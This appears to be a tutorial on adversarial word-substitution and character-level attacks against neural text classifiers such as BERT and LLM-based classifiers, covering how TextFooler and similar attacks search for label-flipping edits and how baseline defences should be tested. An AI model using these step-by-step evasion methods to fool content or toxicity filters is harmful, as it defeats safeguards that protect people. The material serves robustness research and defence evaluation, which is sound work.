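# Baseline defences for neural text classifiers: synonym augmentation, adversarial training, mixup and ensembles

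## How text classifiers are attacked and what a baseline defence is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters, toxicity detectors that screen online comments, and sentiment models that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, and a slight edit to a text can often change the label they assign. Researchers call the edited text an adversarial example if a human reader would still give it the original label. The classifier under attack is called the victim model.

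*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a software library of the same name for running attacks on text classifiers, illustrates the problem with the film review "Perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier labelled it positive with 99 per cent confidence. When an attack program replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier labelled the review negative with a confidence that rounds to 100 per cent.

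### From words to a label

Because a neural network computes with numbers, the software around it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of numbers that represents the token. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. A word-based model stores these vectors in a fixed dictionary, usually with one extra "unknown" entry for any word not in the dictionary.

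The network's layers then combine the embeddings into a single representation of the text, and the last layer turns that representation into logits, one raw score per label. A function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j)

If the classifier gives the review above a logit of 2.3 for positive and −2.3 for negative, the probability of positive is about 0.99. The classifier predicts the label with the largest logit, so with two labels, an attacker only needs to make the wrong label's logit larger than the right one's.

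Architectures differ in the middle layers. A recurrent network, most often an LSTM (long short-term memory), processes tokens in order and carries a running summary forward. BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes all the tokens together. Google trained it to fill in hidden words across a huge body of text, and users then fine-tune it on their own labelled examples. RoBERTa has the same design but was trained for longer on more text. A classifier built on a large language model can work without task-specific training. In the setup that Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Insight to Exploit*, the operator sends the model an instruction along with the text, then maps the model's answer, which is in ordinary words, to a label.

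### A word-substitution attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that changed "perfect" to "spotless". The attacker needs no knowledge of the victim model's internals and sees only the predicted label and its confidence for each submitted text. Each submission counts as one query.

TextFooler starts by ranking the words by importance. It deletes each word separately, queries the victim model with the remaining text, and records how far the correct label's score falls. Suppose (these intermediate figures are invented) that the positive score drops from 0.99 to 0.55 without "perfect", to 0.97 without "performance" and to 0.98 without "actor". The importance scores are then 0.44, 0.02 and 0.01, so "perfect" ranks first. If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler adds the gain in the new label's score to the loss in the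 old one's, which doubles the word's importance in a two-label task. It skips stop words such as "by" and "the" because changing them tends to break the grammar.

TextFooler next lists up to 50 possible replacements for "perfect", choosing the words whose embeddings are closest to its own and have a cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) of at least 0.7 with it. These embeddings are separate from the victim model's. Their designers adjusted them to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart, because ordinary embeddings often place opposites close together. For example, people use "better" and "worst" in similar contexts. TextFooler then drops any candidate that is a different part of speech, so it would drop "perfectly" but keep "spotless".

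TextFooler then checks whether each remaining candidate preserves the sentence's meaning. It puts the candidate into the sentence and passes the old and new versions through a sentence encoder, a separate network that produces one vector per sentence. If the two vectors are too far apart, TextFooler discards the candidate. In one film review that mentioned "melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off.

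Finally, TextFooler queries the victim model with each remaining version. If any version changes the label, TextFooler keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops, as it did with "spotless". Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

Against a BERT classifier for short film reviews, this procedure cut accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent, using 166 queries per review on average and changing about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues changed the same number of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) found that ranking the words made much less difference when the attack could continue through every word of a text. On Yelp reviews, with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, attacks on BERT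 succeeded 53.9 per cent of the time with words in random order and 54.3 per cent with words ranked by deletion. With replacements from another database, HowNet, the gap was wider, at 72.3 against 91.9 per cent. Ranking seems to matter most when the attacker can change only a few words.

The TextAttack library divides any attack into four separate parts: a goal (here, any wrong label), a transformation that generates edits, constraints that rule out bad edits, and a search method for choosing what to try next. Two attacks with different names may share three of these parts.

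The constraints are the most disputable part of these attacks. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that WordNet lists mix different senses of a word and that similarity thresholds let invalid replacements through. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether TextFooler's edits preserved meaning. The average was 3.28, below the 4 that meant "agree". In one review, the attack had replaced "riveting" with "baffling". When the researchers tightened the thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80 per cent to under 20. Jin and colleagues, however, had reported that their own judges gave the original and edited film reviews the same label 92 per cent of the time. Both findings can be right,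 because a swap may change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment. But much of TextFooler's measured success depends on edits that a stricter reader would reject.

### Levels of attack and what the attacker can see

Attackers can edit text at the level of characters, words or sentences, and word substitution is a word-level attack. A character-level attack might turn the review into "Perfcet performance by the actor". A sentence-level attack might rewrite the whole review as "The actor gives a performance without a flaw". Some attacks combine levels.

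*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) uses character edits to exploit the limited dictionaries of word-based models. There are far more possible strings of letters than dictionary entries, so almost any misspelling becomes "unknown" and the model loses the word entirely, though a reader can still recognise it easily. BERT splits rare words into fragments, so it receives the misspelling as an unusual sequence of pieces. Running a spelling checker before the classifier can undo many of these edits, which is one reason other researchers prefer to swap whole words.

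Sentence-level attacks have changed the most. Huq and Pervin knew of only one kind, the insertion of new sentences, when they wrote their 2020 survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*. By the time Chai, Liu and colleagues wrote *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), the category included complete rewrites by large language models. In the results they collect from other studies, such rewrites fooled one hate-speech detector 90.7 per cent of the time and one misinformation detector 15.7 per cent of the time. At the character level, look-alike letters and invisible characters reduced another hate-speech detector's accuracy from 91.8 to 13.1 per cent. These figures cannot be used to rank the levels of attack, because the models and datasets differ.

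Attackers also differ in what they can see. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. These are usually labels with confidence scores, as with TextFooler, but sometimes labels alone, as Sultana and colleagues assume for classifiers built on large language models. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each word's embedding. The attacker can then rank all the words at once instead of deleting them one by one. The A2T attack in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) ranks words this way. The benefit is mostly speed. In the Yelp test with WordNet synonyms, Yoo and colleagues needed 94 queries per review with gradient ranking and 238 with deletion, for nearly the same success.

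Five attacks turn up again and again in papers on defence:

- TextFooler swaps important words for their neighbours in a synonym-friendly embedding space, subject to the part-of-speech and sentence-similarity checks above.
- PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from WordNet and orders the swaps by combining each word's influence on the prediction with the damage its best replacement does.
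- DeepWordBug, from Gao and colleagues, misspells the most important words by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting letters.
- TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, tries four character edits and one word swap on each important word and keeps whichever lowers the correct label's score the most.
- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, has a second copy of BERT propose replacements that fit the surrounding sentence.

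BERT-Attack chooses replacement words using a model trained to fill gaps in text. Such a model assigns similar probabilities to "terrible" and "spotless" before "performance by the actor", so for sentiment tasks BERT-Attack filters out antonyms with a dictionary. With this filter, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 5.1 per cent with 273 queries per text, while TextFooler reduced it to 6.6 per cent with 743.

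All five attacks use the victim model's responses to construct their edits, which is typical. *SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) reviewed 14 black-box attacks from 2018 to 2020 and found that 13 search this way. The discussion of unfamiliar attacks separately covers those that append a nonsense suffix to a large language model's prompt.

### Why text is harder than images

Adversarial examples first drew attention in image recognition, where attacks are easier because pixel values are close to continuous. The attacker computes the gradient and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and the picture looks the same as before. Text is discrete, so it doesn't allow such small changes. If the attacker slightly shifts the embedding of "perfect", the result generally matches no word in the vocabulary. Every edit to the text is also visible, since a reader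 can see that "spotless" is a different word.

Discreteness also makes gradients less reliable, because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change to the input, and replacing a word is a large change. Ren and colleagues compared gradient-based word swaps with PWWS, which tries synonyms out on the model, by attacking an LSTM that classified film reviews with 84.86 per cent accuracy. The gradient-based swaps reduced its accuracy to 14.57 per cent, and PWWS reduced it to 2.00 per cent.

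So the attacker has to search, and the space is enormous. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, every word offers T + 1 options, counting the choice to leave it alone. The number of altered texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1

where the final 1 removes the unaltered original. Take the three content words of the review, "perfect", "performance" and "actor", with four replacements each: 5^3 − 1 = 124 altered reviews. With 50 replacements each, the figure is 132,650. A review with 20 replaceable words and only four options for each already has about 95 trillion variants. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the permitted variants of real reviews from the film site IMDB and found a median of 10^31 and a maximum of 10^271.

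Limiting the number of words an attacker may change still leaves many possible variants. With at most three changes, that 20-word review has 76,080 variants, and *SAFER* (2020) notes that the count grows exponentially with the number of changes allowed.

Attackers use greedy search to limit the number of queries. TextFooler chooses a replacement for one word before it considers the next, so the five-word review with 50 candidates for each content word needs at most 156 queries: one for the original, five for the ranking and 150 for the candidates. But a greedy attack can fail on a text even when an adversarial example exists. In the Yelp test with WordNet synonyms, greedy search with deletion ranking succeeded 54.3 per cent of the time. Particle swarm optimisation, which evolves a population of altered texts, succeeded 74.9 per cent of the time but used almost 29,000 queries per review.

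The number of possible edits also limits the defender, who cannot train a classifier on 10^31 versions of every review. Every practical defence must either use a small sample of those edits or work on something other than the text.

### What a baseline defence is for

A baseline defence is a simple, established method that researchers test alongside a new one, using the same victim model, data and attack. The comparison shows how much of an improvement required the new idea. In Jia and colleagues' IMDB experiments, a normally trained model kept 8 per cent accuracy under word substitution, a model trained with plain data augmentation kept 35 per cent, and their own method, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, kept 75 per cent. Its 40-point gain over augmentation is still large, and is a fairer measure of the new method than its 67-point gain over normal training.

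A defence also has to be compared with baselines on the models it claims to improve. The SHIELD paper compares its defence with six others, among them mixup, adversarial training and three kinds of ensemble. Le and colleagues tested the ensembles only on the smaller recurrent and convolutional networks, because several copies of BERT or RoBERTa would not fit in their graphics card's memory. Baselines also matter in their own right to someone who has to protect a working spam filter, since one of them may be good enough.

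Four kinds of defence are most often used as baselines. Synonym augmentation adds copies of the training texts with some words randomly replaced by synonyms. The copies keep their original labels, so "spotless performance by the actor" is labelled positive. Adversarial training uses deliberately chosen changes instead of random ones, either by adding texts that an attack has produced or by shifting the embeddings in the direction that most increases the model's error. Mixup trains the classifier on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels, so a blend of 70 per cent positive review and 30 per cent negative review is labelled 0.7 positive. Ensembles combine the predictions of several models, in the hope that an edit that makes one model misclassify a text will not do the same to the rest.

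## Setting up a fair attack test

Most of the decisions that make a comparison fair come before anyone trains a defence. The researcher first chooses which texts to attack, what the attacker may do to them and which figures to report, then trains the models and runs the whole attack separately against each one. Someone who sets the attacker's limits after seeing results can easily, without meaning to, pick settings that make a preferred method look better.

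Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the TextDefender benchmark in *Searching for an Effective Defender* because earlier papers on defence had used different synonym lists and different limits on the number of queries and changed words. Its settings are a sensible starting point, even for readers who doubt its ranking of defences.

### Choosing the texts

TextDefender uses two datasets, AG News and IMDB. AG News contains short news items in four topics, averaging 44 words, and IMDB contains film reviews averaging 208 words. A longer text gives the attacker more places to edit. TextFooler cut an undefended BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.5 to 19.1 per cent on AG News and from 92.1 to 10.3 per cent on IMDB, even though it was allowed to change a smaller share of the words in IMDB reviews.

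Clean accuracy is quick to measure, so it should come from the whole test set. Attacks are slow, so most researchers run them on a sample. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts per dataset. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts, but only 488 of IMDB's 25,000 test reviews. Every model should be tested on the same sample. An accuracy near 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way with 1,000 texts, and about 3.5 with 488.

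The random seed can matter more than the sample. It sets the order of the training texts and the starting values of the classifier's last layer. Si and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on IMDB three times, changing only the seed, and ran a new PWWS attack on each version. Accuracy under attack was 15.98, 27.46 and 17.21 per cent. A ten-point gain in a single run may therefore come from the seed rather than the defence, so three to five seeds per method are a reasonable minimum.

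### The four figures to report

Suppose that a classifier labels C of N test texts correctly and the attacker then flips F of those correct labels. Three of the standard figures follow directly:

clean accuracy = C / N

accuracy under attack = (C − F) / N

attack success rate = F / C

The fourth, the query count, is the average number of queries per text.

Take an invented case with 1,000 texts, 945 of them correct at first, 752 of which the attacker flips. Clean accuracy is 94.5 per cent. The classifier still labels 193 texts correctly, so accuracy under attack is 19.3 per cent, and the attack success rate is 752 / 945, or 79.6 per cent. The 55 texts that the classifier got wrong from the start count as errors in the accuracy under attack but drop out of the success rate. The figures are therefore linked:

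accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Published results can be checked quickly, because accuracy under attack should equal clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. For undefended BERT under TextFooler, TextDefender reports 94.5 per cent clean accuracy, 19.1 per cent accuracy under attack and a 79.6 per cent attack success rate. The formula predicts 19.3 per cent accuracy under attack. This small gap is harmless, since Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test set and the other two figures on their sample. A gap of several points would need an explanation.

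The attack success rate alone can mislead when a defence reduces clean accuracy. A defended model might label 850 of the 1,000 texts correctly, and the attack might then succeed on 660 of those. The attack success rate would be 77.6 per cent, lower than before the defence, but accuracy under attack would also have fallen, to 19.0 per cent.

Query counts measure the attacker's effort. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, note that queries cost money and that a flood of near-identical texts may expose the attacker. Effort also varies widely between attacks. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, attacked five language models on sentiment classification and found that word-level attacks were more effective but character-level attacks needed fewer edits and queries. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to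 Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an evolutionary attack reduced accuracy further than BAE, an attack that takes its replacement words from BERT, but used nearly twice as many queries and changed the texts slightly more.

### Attacking every model afresh

A static test builds adversarial examples against one model, usually the undefended one, and reuses them on all the others. A targeted test runs the attack again for each model. Si and colleagues showed that the two tests can give very different results even when no defence is used. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and attacked it with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 5.66 per cent. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data with a new seed. The new model correctly labelled 45.36 per cent of the adversarial test set built against the first model. When they ran the attack on the new model itself, its accuracy fell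 to 3.46 per cent.

| BERT model | SST-2, old examples | SST-2, fresh attack | IMDB, old examples | IMDB, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.66 | 5.66 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| First new seed | 45.36 | 3.46 | 76.64 | 1.64 |
| Second new seed | 45.80 | 2.97 | 76.23 | 2.46 |

On IMDB, a static test makes a change of seed look like a defence worth more than 70 points.

This is probably because attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so many adversarial examples lie just past one model's decision boundary. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen TextFooler attempts against BERT. Nine succeeded, and in seven of those the wrong label had a confidence below 66 per cent. A model with a slightly different boundary will classify many such texts correctly by luck, but a new attack on that model only has to search a little further.

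Si and colleagues found that some papers did not state which test had been run, and had to email the authors to find out. They blame this for conflicting conclusions in the literature. The query count can be a clue, because if a paper reports a separate count for each defended model, the attack must have been run on each one. Static results are still useful as a measure of transfer, meaning how well examples made on a copy work against a model the attacker cannot query, but they belong in a separate column.

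Running targeted tests on five models (one undefended and four baselines), with three seeds each, three attacks and 1,000 texts at around 400 queries per text, takes about 18 million queries. If that is too many, it is better to use fewer texts or attacks than to reuse old examples.

### Limiting the attacker

TextDefender imposes four limits on every attack:

- The sentence encoder's similarity score between the original and edited texts must be at least 0.84.
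- The attacker may consider at most 50 replacements for each word.
- The attacker may change at most 30 per cent of the words in an AG News item and 10 per cent in an IMDB review, or about 13 and 20 words in texts of average length.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words, which is 2,200 for an average AG News item and 10,400 for an average IMDB review.

Li and colleagues chose the second and third limits by experiment. They ran five attacks against undefended BERT while raising the number of candidate replacements for each word. Accuracy under attack fell until there were about 50 candidates, then levelled off. Allowing more candidates makes the attack stronger but the examples worse. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* classifies each attacked word's 30 nearest neighbours in the embeddings that TextFooler uses. On average,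 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word.

The cap on changed words does limit attacks. When Si and colleagues attacked RoBERTa on IMDB with PWWS and no such cap, the attack replaced 37 per cent of the words on average. The query cap has little effect on greedy attacks, since TextFooler needed only 317 queries per AG News item against undefended BERT. It mainly rules out longer searches. Morris and colleagues compared two searches under the same constraints on film reviews of about 20 words. A genetic algorithm succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time with about 3,200 queries per review, while greedy search succeeded 91.1 per cent of the time with 77. TextDefender's cap would have stopped the genetic algorithm at around 1,000 queries. A defender who expects a determined attacker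 should raise this limit.

The similarity limit can greatly change an attack's success rate. BERT-Attack and BAE work in much the same way, but BERT-Attack requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2, while BAE requires 0.936. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews of 93.47 per cent for BERT-Attack and 31.50 per cent for BAE.

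Even the number 0.84 needs a unit. Li and colleagues describe it as a cosine similarity and take it from the TextFooler paper. According to Hauser and colleagues, TextFooler's official threshold of 0.841 is an angular similarity, calculated as

angular similarity = 1 − (angle between the two vectors) / π

with the angle in radians. That corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.878, so a researcher who enters 0.84 as a cosine gives the attacker more freedom than TextFooler was meant to have.

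TextDefender's four limits do not include a minimum similarity between the original word and its replacement, which may be the most powerful limit. When Hauser and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the swapped words, the success rate of PWWS on AG News fell from 64.95 to 16.38 per cent. Morris and colleagues removed one constraint at a time from their strict version of TextFooler, which succeeded on 5.3 per cent of Yelp reviews. The success rate rose to 5.8 per cent without the grammar checker, 22.9 per cent without the sentence-similarity limit and 74.6 per cent without the word-similarity limit. Both teams give TextFooler's own word-similarity limit as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues describe it as 0.7. Reporting the values in the code that ran is therefore safer than citing an attack by name.

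Lax limits make a new attack look stronger. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of an earlier genetic attack, but TextFooler accepted word similarities as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues held the limits equal, the genetic search was more successful. Strict limits make a defence look better, because accuracy under attack rises for every model. They also make defences harder to compare. Under the strict constraints, an undefended BERT lost only 13.9 per cent of its correct IMDB labels, so even a perfect defence could save no more than that, and the differences between good defences would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Very loose limits can also hide differences, because every model's accuracy may fall close to zero. Running the comparison at two settings, TextDefender's and a stricter one, shows whether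 the ranking depends on the choice of limits.

A fair test should also limit what the defender knows. TextDefender gives no defence access to the attacker's synonym list, and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) likewise say in *S-GBT* that such access is often unrealistic.

### Checking that the attack can see the scores

If the confidence score that guides an attack such as TextFooler barely moves, the search fails even though adversarial examples exist. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this with a trick that changes no predictions. They divided a trained classifier's logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax step:

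p(label k) = exp(z_k / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all labels j)

The earlier film review has logits of 2.3 and −2.3, which give the positive label a probability of 0.99. If deleting a word shrinks the logits to 1.5 and −1.5, the probability drops to 0.95, and the attacker learns that the word matters. With T = 0.1, the probability is 1 to more than ten decimal places in both cases, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

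On short film reviews, a low temperature raised the classifier's accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82 to 54.35 per cent without changing any text's predicted label. Training can produce the same effect by accident. One adversarial training method that Raina and colleagues tested rescaled its gradients, which made the model almost 100 per cent confident about everything. The model's accuracy under TextFooler appeared to be 56.54 per cent, but it fell to 18.36 per cent once they corrected the confidence.

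The correction takes little compute. The tester finds the temperature that makes the model's probabilities best fit the labels of a clean validation set, runs the attack on the rescaled model, and then scores the original model on the resulting examples. This was not enough for models with too little confidence, so Raina and colleagues had to search directly for the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy under attack. They recommend at least the simple correction in every robustness test. An ensemble that returns votes instead of averaged scores can obstruct the attacker in a similar way.

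### Do the edited texts keep their label and meaning?

An attack program cannot check whether a reader would still give the edited text its original label, so published success rates count some texts whose correct label has changed.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest study of that question. In it, 378 people judged texts from nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. They labelled 88.78 per cent of the unaltered texts correctly, but only 71.86 per cent of the adversarial ones. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9 per cent, not significantly below that for unaltered texts. It was 74.8 for PWWS, 71.1 for BERT-Attack and 55.4 for BAE, the last of which is close to chance. All the texts were 50 words or shorter, and longer ones may keep their apparent sentiment better when edited. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural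 Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that people labelled edited IMDB reviews only 2 per cent less accurately than the originals, though that figure comes from the attack's developers.

Results look much worse when researchers ask people about meaning. Hauser and colleagues showed people single word swaps with a few words of context and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, only 24 per cent of swaps scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The researchers counted an attack as valid only if all its swaps scored above 5. If each swap has a 24 per cent chance of passing, two swaps both pass about 6 per cent of the time, and three all pass about 1 per cent of the time. Allowing for how many words each attack changes, they estimated that 96 to 99 per cent of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

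Dyrmishi and colleagues' results suggest that about 86 per cent of TextFooler's examples are valid, while Hauser and colleagues' suggest about 4 per cent. The figures differ mainly because the first study asked whether the label survived and the second whether the meaning did, and one dubious word swap in a long review seldom changes the label. For testing a sentiment or spam classifier, whether the label survives is the relevant question, and the 4 per cent figure is too harsh. The stricter standard matters more where the exact wording carries the message, as with misinformation. For example, *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a contest on attacking credibility classifiers, found through manual checks that only 11 per cent of its adversarial examples kept their meaning, far fewer than the automatic scores had suggested.

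Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study said that 40.6 per cent of the adversarial texts contained grammatical errors absent from the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33 per cent of the adversarial texts, against 21.43 per cent of the unaltered ones. A spam filter has to handle clumsy writing anyway, so an ungrammatical attack on it may still be realistic, but a phishing email that looks machine-altered is less likely to fool its reader. People became more suspicious as an attack changed more words, but the number of changes had no measurable effect on whether they gave the right label. Capping the number of changed words therefore seems to make examples look more natural without making their labels more reliable.

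Automatic filters can miss changes in meaning and grammatical errors. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, sentence similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above even when the researchers replaced up to ten words with random common ones, and antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. The grammar checker LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per text after the researchers deliberately broke an average of 4.37 verbs in each. People also find it hard to fool a classifier while preserving a text's sentiment. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers tried to do this by swapping words, and only 58 per cent of the texts that fooled the classifier kept the intended sentiment.

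Invalid examples can distort a comparison between defences as well as inflate the attack's success. If an attacker changes "riveting" to "baffling" in a review, the classifier's new label may be correct, but the test counts it as a failure. A defence that makes the model ignore such words would therefore score better.

A human check on a sample of flipped texts gives a rough estimate of how much invalid edits distort the result. Suppose people label the edited texts correctly 17 percentage points less often than the originals, about the average gap in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. In the invented test above, about 128 of the 752 flips would be invalid. Counting all of them as correct would raise the classifier's accuracy under attack from 19.3 to 32.1 per cent. The true figure probably lies between the two, because the attacker might have found valid edits for some of these texts if the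 invalid ones had been rejected.

The wording of the question affects judges' answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. So they asked judges whether "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", and highlighted the differences. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of filtered adversarial examples, offers a usable rule for checking labels. Five people label each text, and it stays only if at least four agree and their label matches the original. For most of the attacks on its sentiment task, filtering removed around 90 per cent of the examples.

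### Checklist

- Draw one random sample of about 1,000 test texts and use it for every model.
- Write down the attack's limits before training: sentence similarity and its scale, word similarity, replacements per word, share of words changed, and queries.
- Keep the attacker's synonym list away from the defences.
- Train each method with at least three seeds and report the spread.
- Correct each model's confidence on clean validation texts before attacking it.
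- Run every attack afresh against every model, and label any static results as such.
- Report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, attack success rate and query count together.
- Repeat the comparison with stricter limits.
- Have people label a mixed sample of flipped and unaltered texts, without telling them which is which.

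## Training on randomly substituted synonyms

Synonym augmentation is the simplest of the four baselines and needs no attack program. The defender trains the classifier on the original texts and on copies with randomly substituted synonyms. Training on many wordings of each text should make the classifier less likely to change its prediction when an attacker swaps a word.

The defender has to decide where the synonyms come from, what share of the words to swap and how many copies to make. Common sources are WordNet and counter-fitted embeddings, which TextFooler uses. Adding four copies of each text makes the training set five times as large, so training takes more compute. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) keeps the training set at its original size by drawing new random swaps in every epoch (one pass through the training data), so the classifier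 trains on different wordings each time.

### EDA, paraphrasing and clean accuracy

The best-known recipe comes from Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, short for "easy data augmentation". It makes each copy with one of four random edits: replacing words with WordNet synonyms, inserting synonyms at random positions, swapping the positions of two words, or deleting words. The share of words to edit and the number of copies depend on how much training data there is:

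| Training texts | Share of words edited | Copies per text |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 16 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 5,000 or more | 10% | 4 |

A dictionary such as WordNet lists synonyms for different senses of a word, so synonym replacement can pick one that doesn't fit the context. In Wei and Zou's example, it turns "the back roads of life" into "the backward road of life".

EDA raised average clean accuracy across five datasets and two kinds of network from 76.9 to 79.9 per cent with 500 training texts, but only from 87.8 to 88.6 per cent with the full training sets. Synonym replacement alone improved accuracy when it changed few words but reduced it when it changed many. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for pre-trained models such as BERT and did not test EDA against an attack.

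EDA's accuracy gains may have little to do with synonyms. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, got better results than EDA on all five of their datasets by only inserting punctuation marks at random. A classifier can't learn which words are synonyms from random punctuation, so both methods probably help mainly by making a small training set harder to memorise. EDA's accuracy gains are therefore not evidence of robustness.

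Large language models can now rewrite whole sentences instead of swapping single words. The rewrite must not change the label, so the prompt in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) tells the model to "keep the original meaning and emotional tone exactly". *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) compares asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for one paraphrase at a time with asking for several at once. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to produce more varied paraphrases.

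The evidence that LLM paraphrasing beats older augmentation methods is mixed even for clean accuracy. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Piedboeuf and Langlais in which GPT-3.5 paraphrases improved classifiers, but not significantly more than established methods did. This research aims at clean accuracy, so it remains unclear whether such paraphrases help against an attacker. They might help against sentence-level attacks because they vary sentence structure, which word swaps cannot do, but they are still a small random sample of the possible rewrites.

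### Random swaps under attack

Jia and colleagues tested random augmentation under favourable conditions, choosing replacements at random from the same synonym list that the attacker used. They added four altered copies of each training text, then ran a genetic attack, which keeps a population of 60 altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them, here for 40 rounds. Accuracy on IMDB under this attack was only the 35 per cent mentioned earlier. Even with up to 64 copies per text, accuracy under attack fell far short of their certified method's.

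Classifiers trained on random synonyms remain vulnerable to attacks that use a stronger search. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, trained classifiers on texts in which they had replaced every word with a random synonym. They also averaged predictions over 16 randomly altered copies of each test text, which made this baseline somewhat stronger than augmentation alone. On IMDB, a convolutional network with this defence kept 75.0 per cent accuracy under PWWS, a greedy attack, but only 39.9 per cent under the stronger genetic attack. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other, BERT with this defence kept 72.7 per cent under PWWS and 27.0 per cent under the genetic attack. An undefended BERT kept 19.9 per cent under the genetic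 attack, so the defence added only 7.1 percentage points.

Published scores for this baseline need some caution, because implementation can evidently change a baseline's score by dozens of points. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, reported 27.2 per cent under PWWS and 13.3 per cent under the genetic attack for the same convolutional network and defence.

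### Why random swaps miss the worst case

Random augmentation and an attacker work on different quantities:

average loss = mean of the classifier's error over all permitted versions of a text

worst-case loss = largest error over the same versions

Training on random copies reduces the average loss, while the attacker looks for the version with the largest.

Suppose that a positive review has 10 replaceable words, each with five options: the original word and four synonyms. That gives 5^10 = 9,765,625 versions. The classifier's positive logit starts 4.6 above its negative one, as in the earlier review. For each word, one synonym is harmful and narrows this gap by 0.6, while the other three leave it unchanged. (These numbers are invented, and real effects do not add up so neatly.) The label flips once the review contains eight harmful synonyms, because 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, which is more than 4.6.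 There are 720 versions with exactly eight harmful synonyms, 40 with nine and one with ten, so 761 versions are misclassified, or about one in 12,800.

A random copy contains two harmful synonyms on average, which reduce the gap to 3.4 and still leave the positive label with a probability of 0.97. The classifier already labels such a copy correctly, so training on it changes very little. The chance that any of the 761 dangerous versions appears is about 0.03 per cent with four random copies and about 0.5 per cent with 64. EDA's settings are even less likely to help. If the review is 20 words long, editing 10 per cent of it changes only two words, so no copy can contain eight harmful synonyms.

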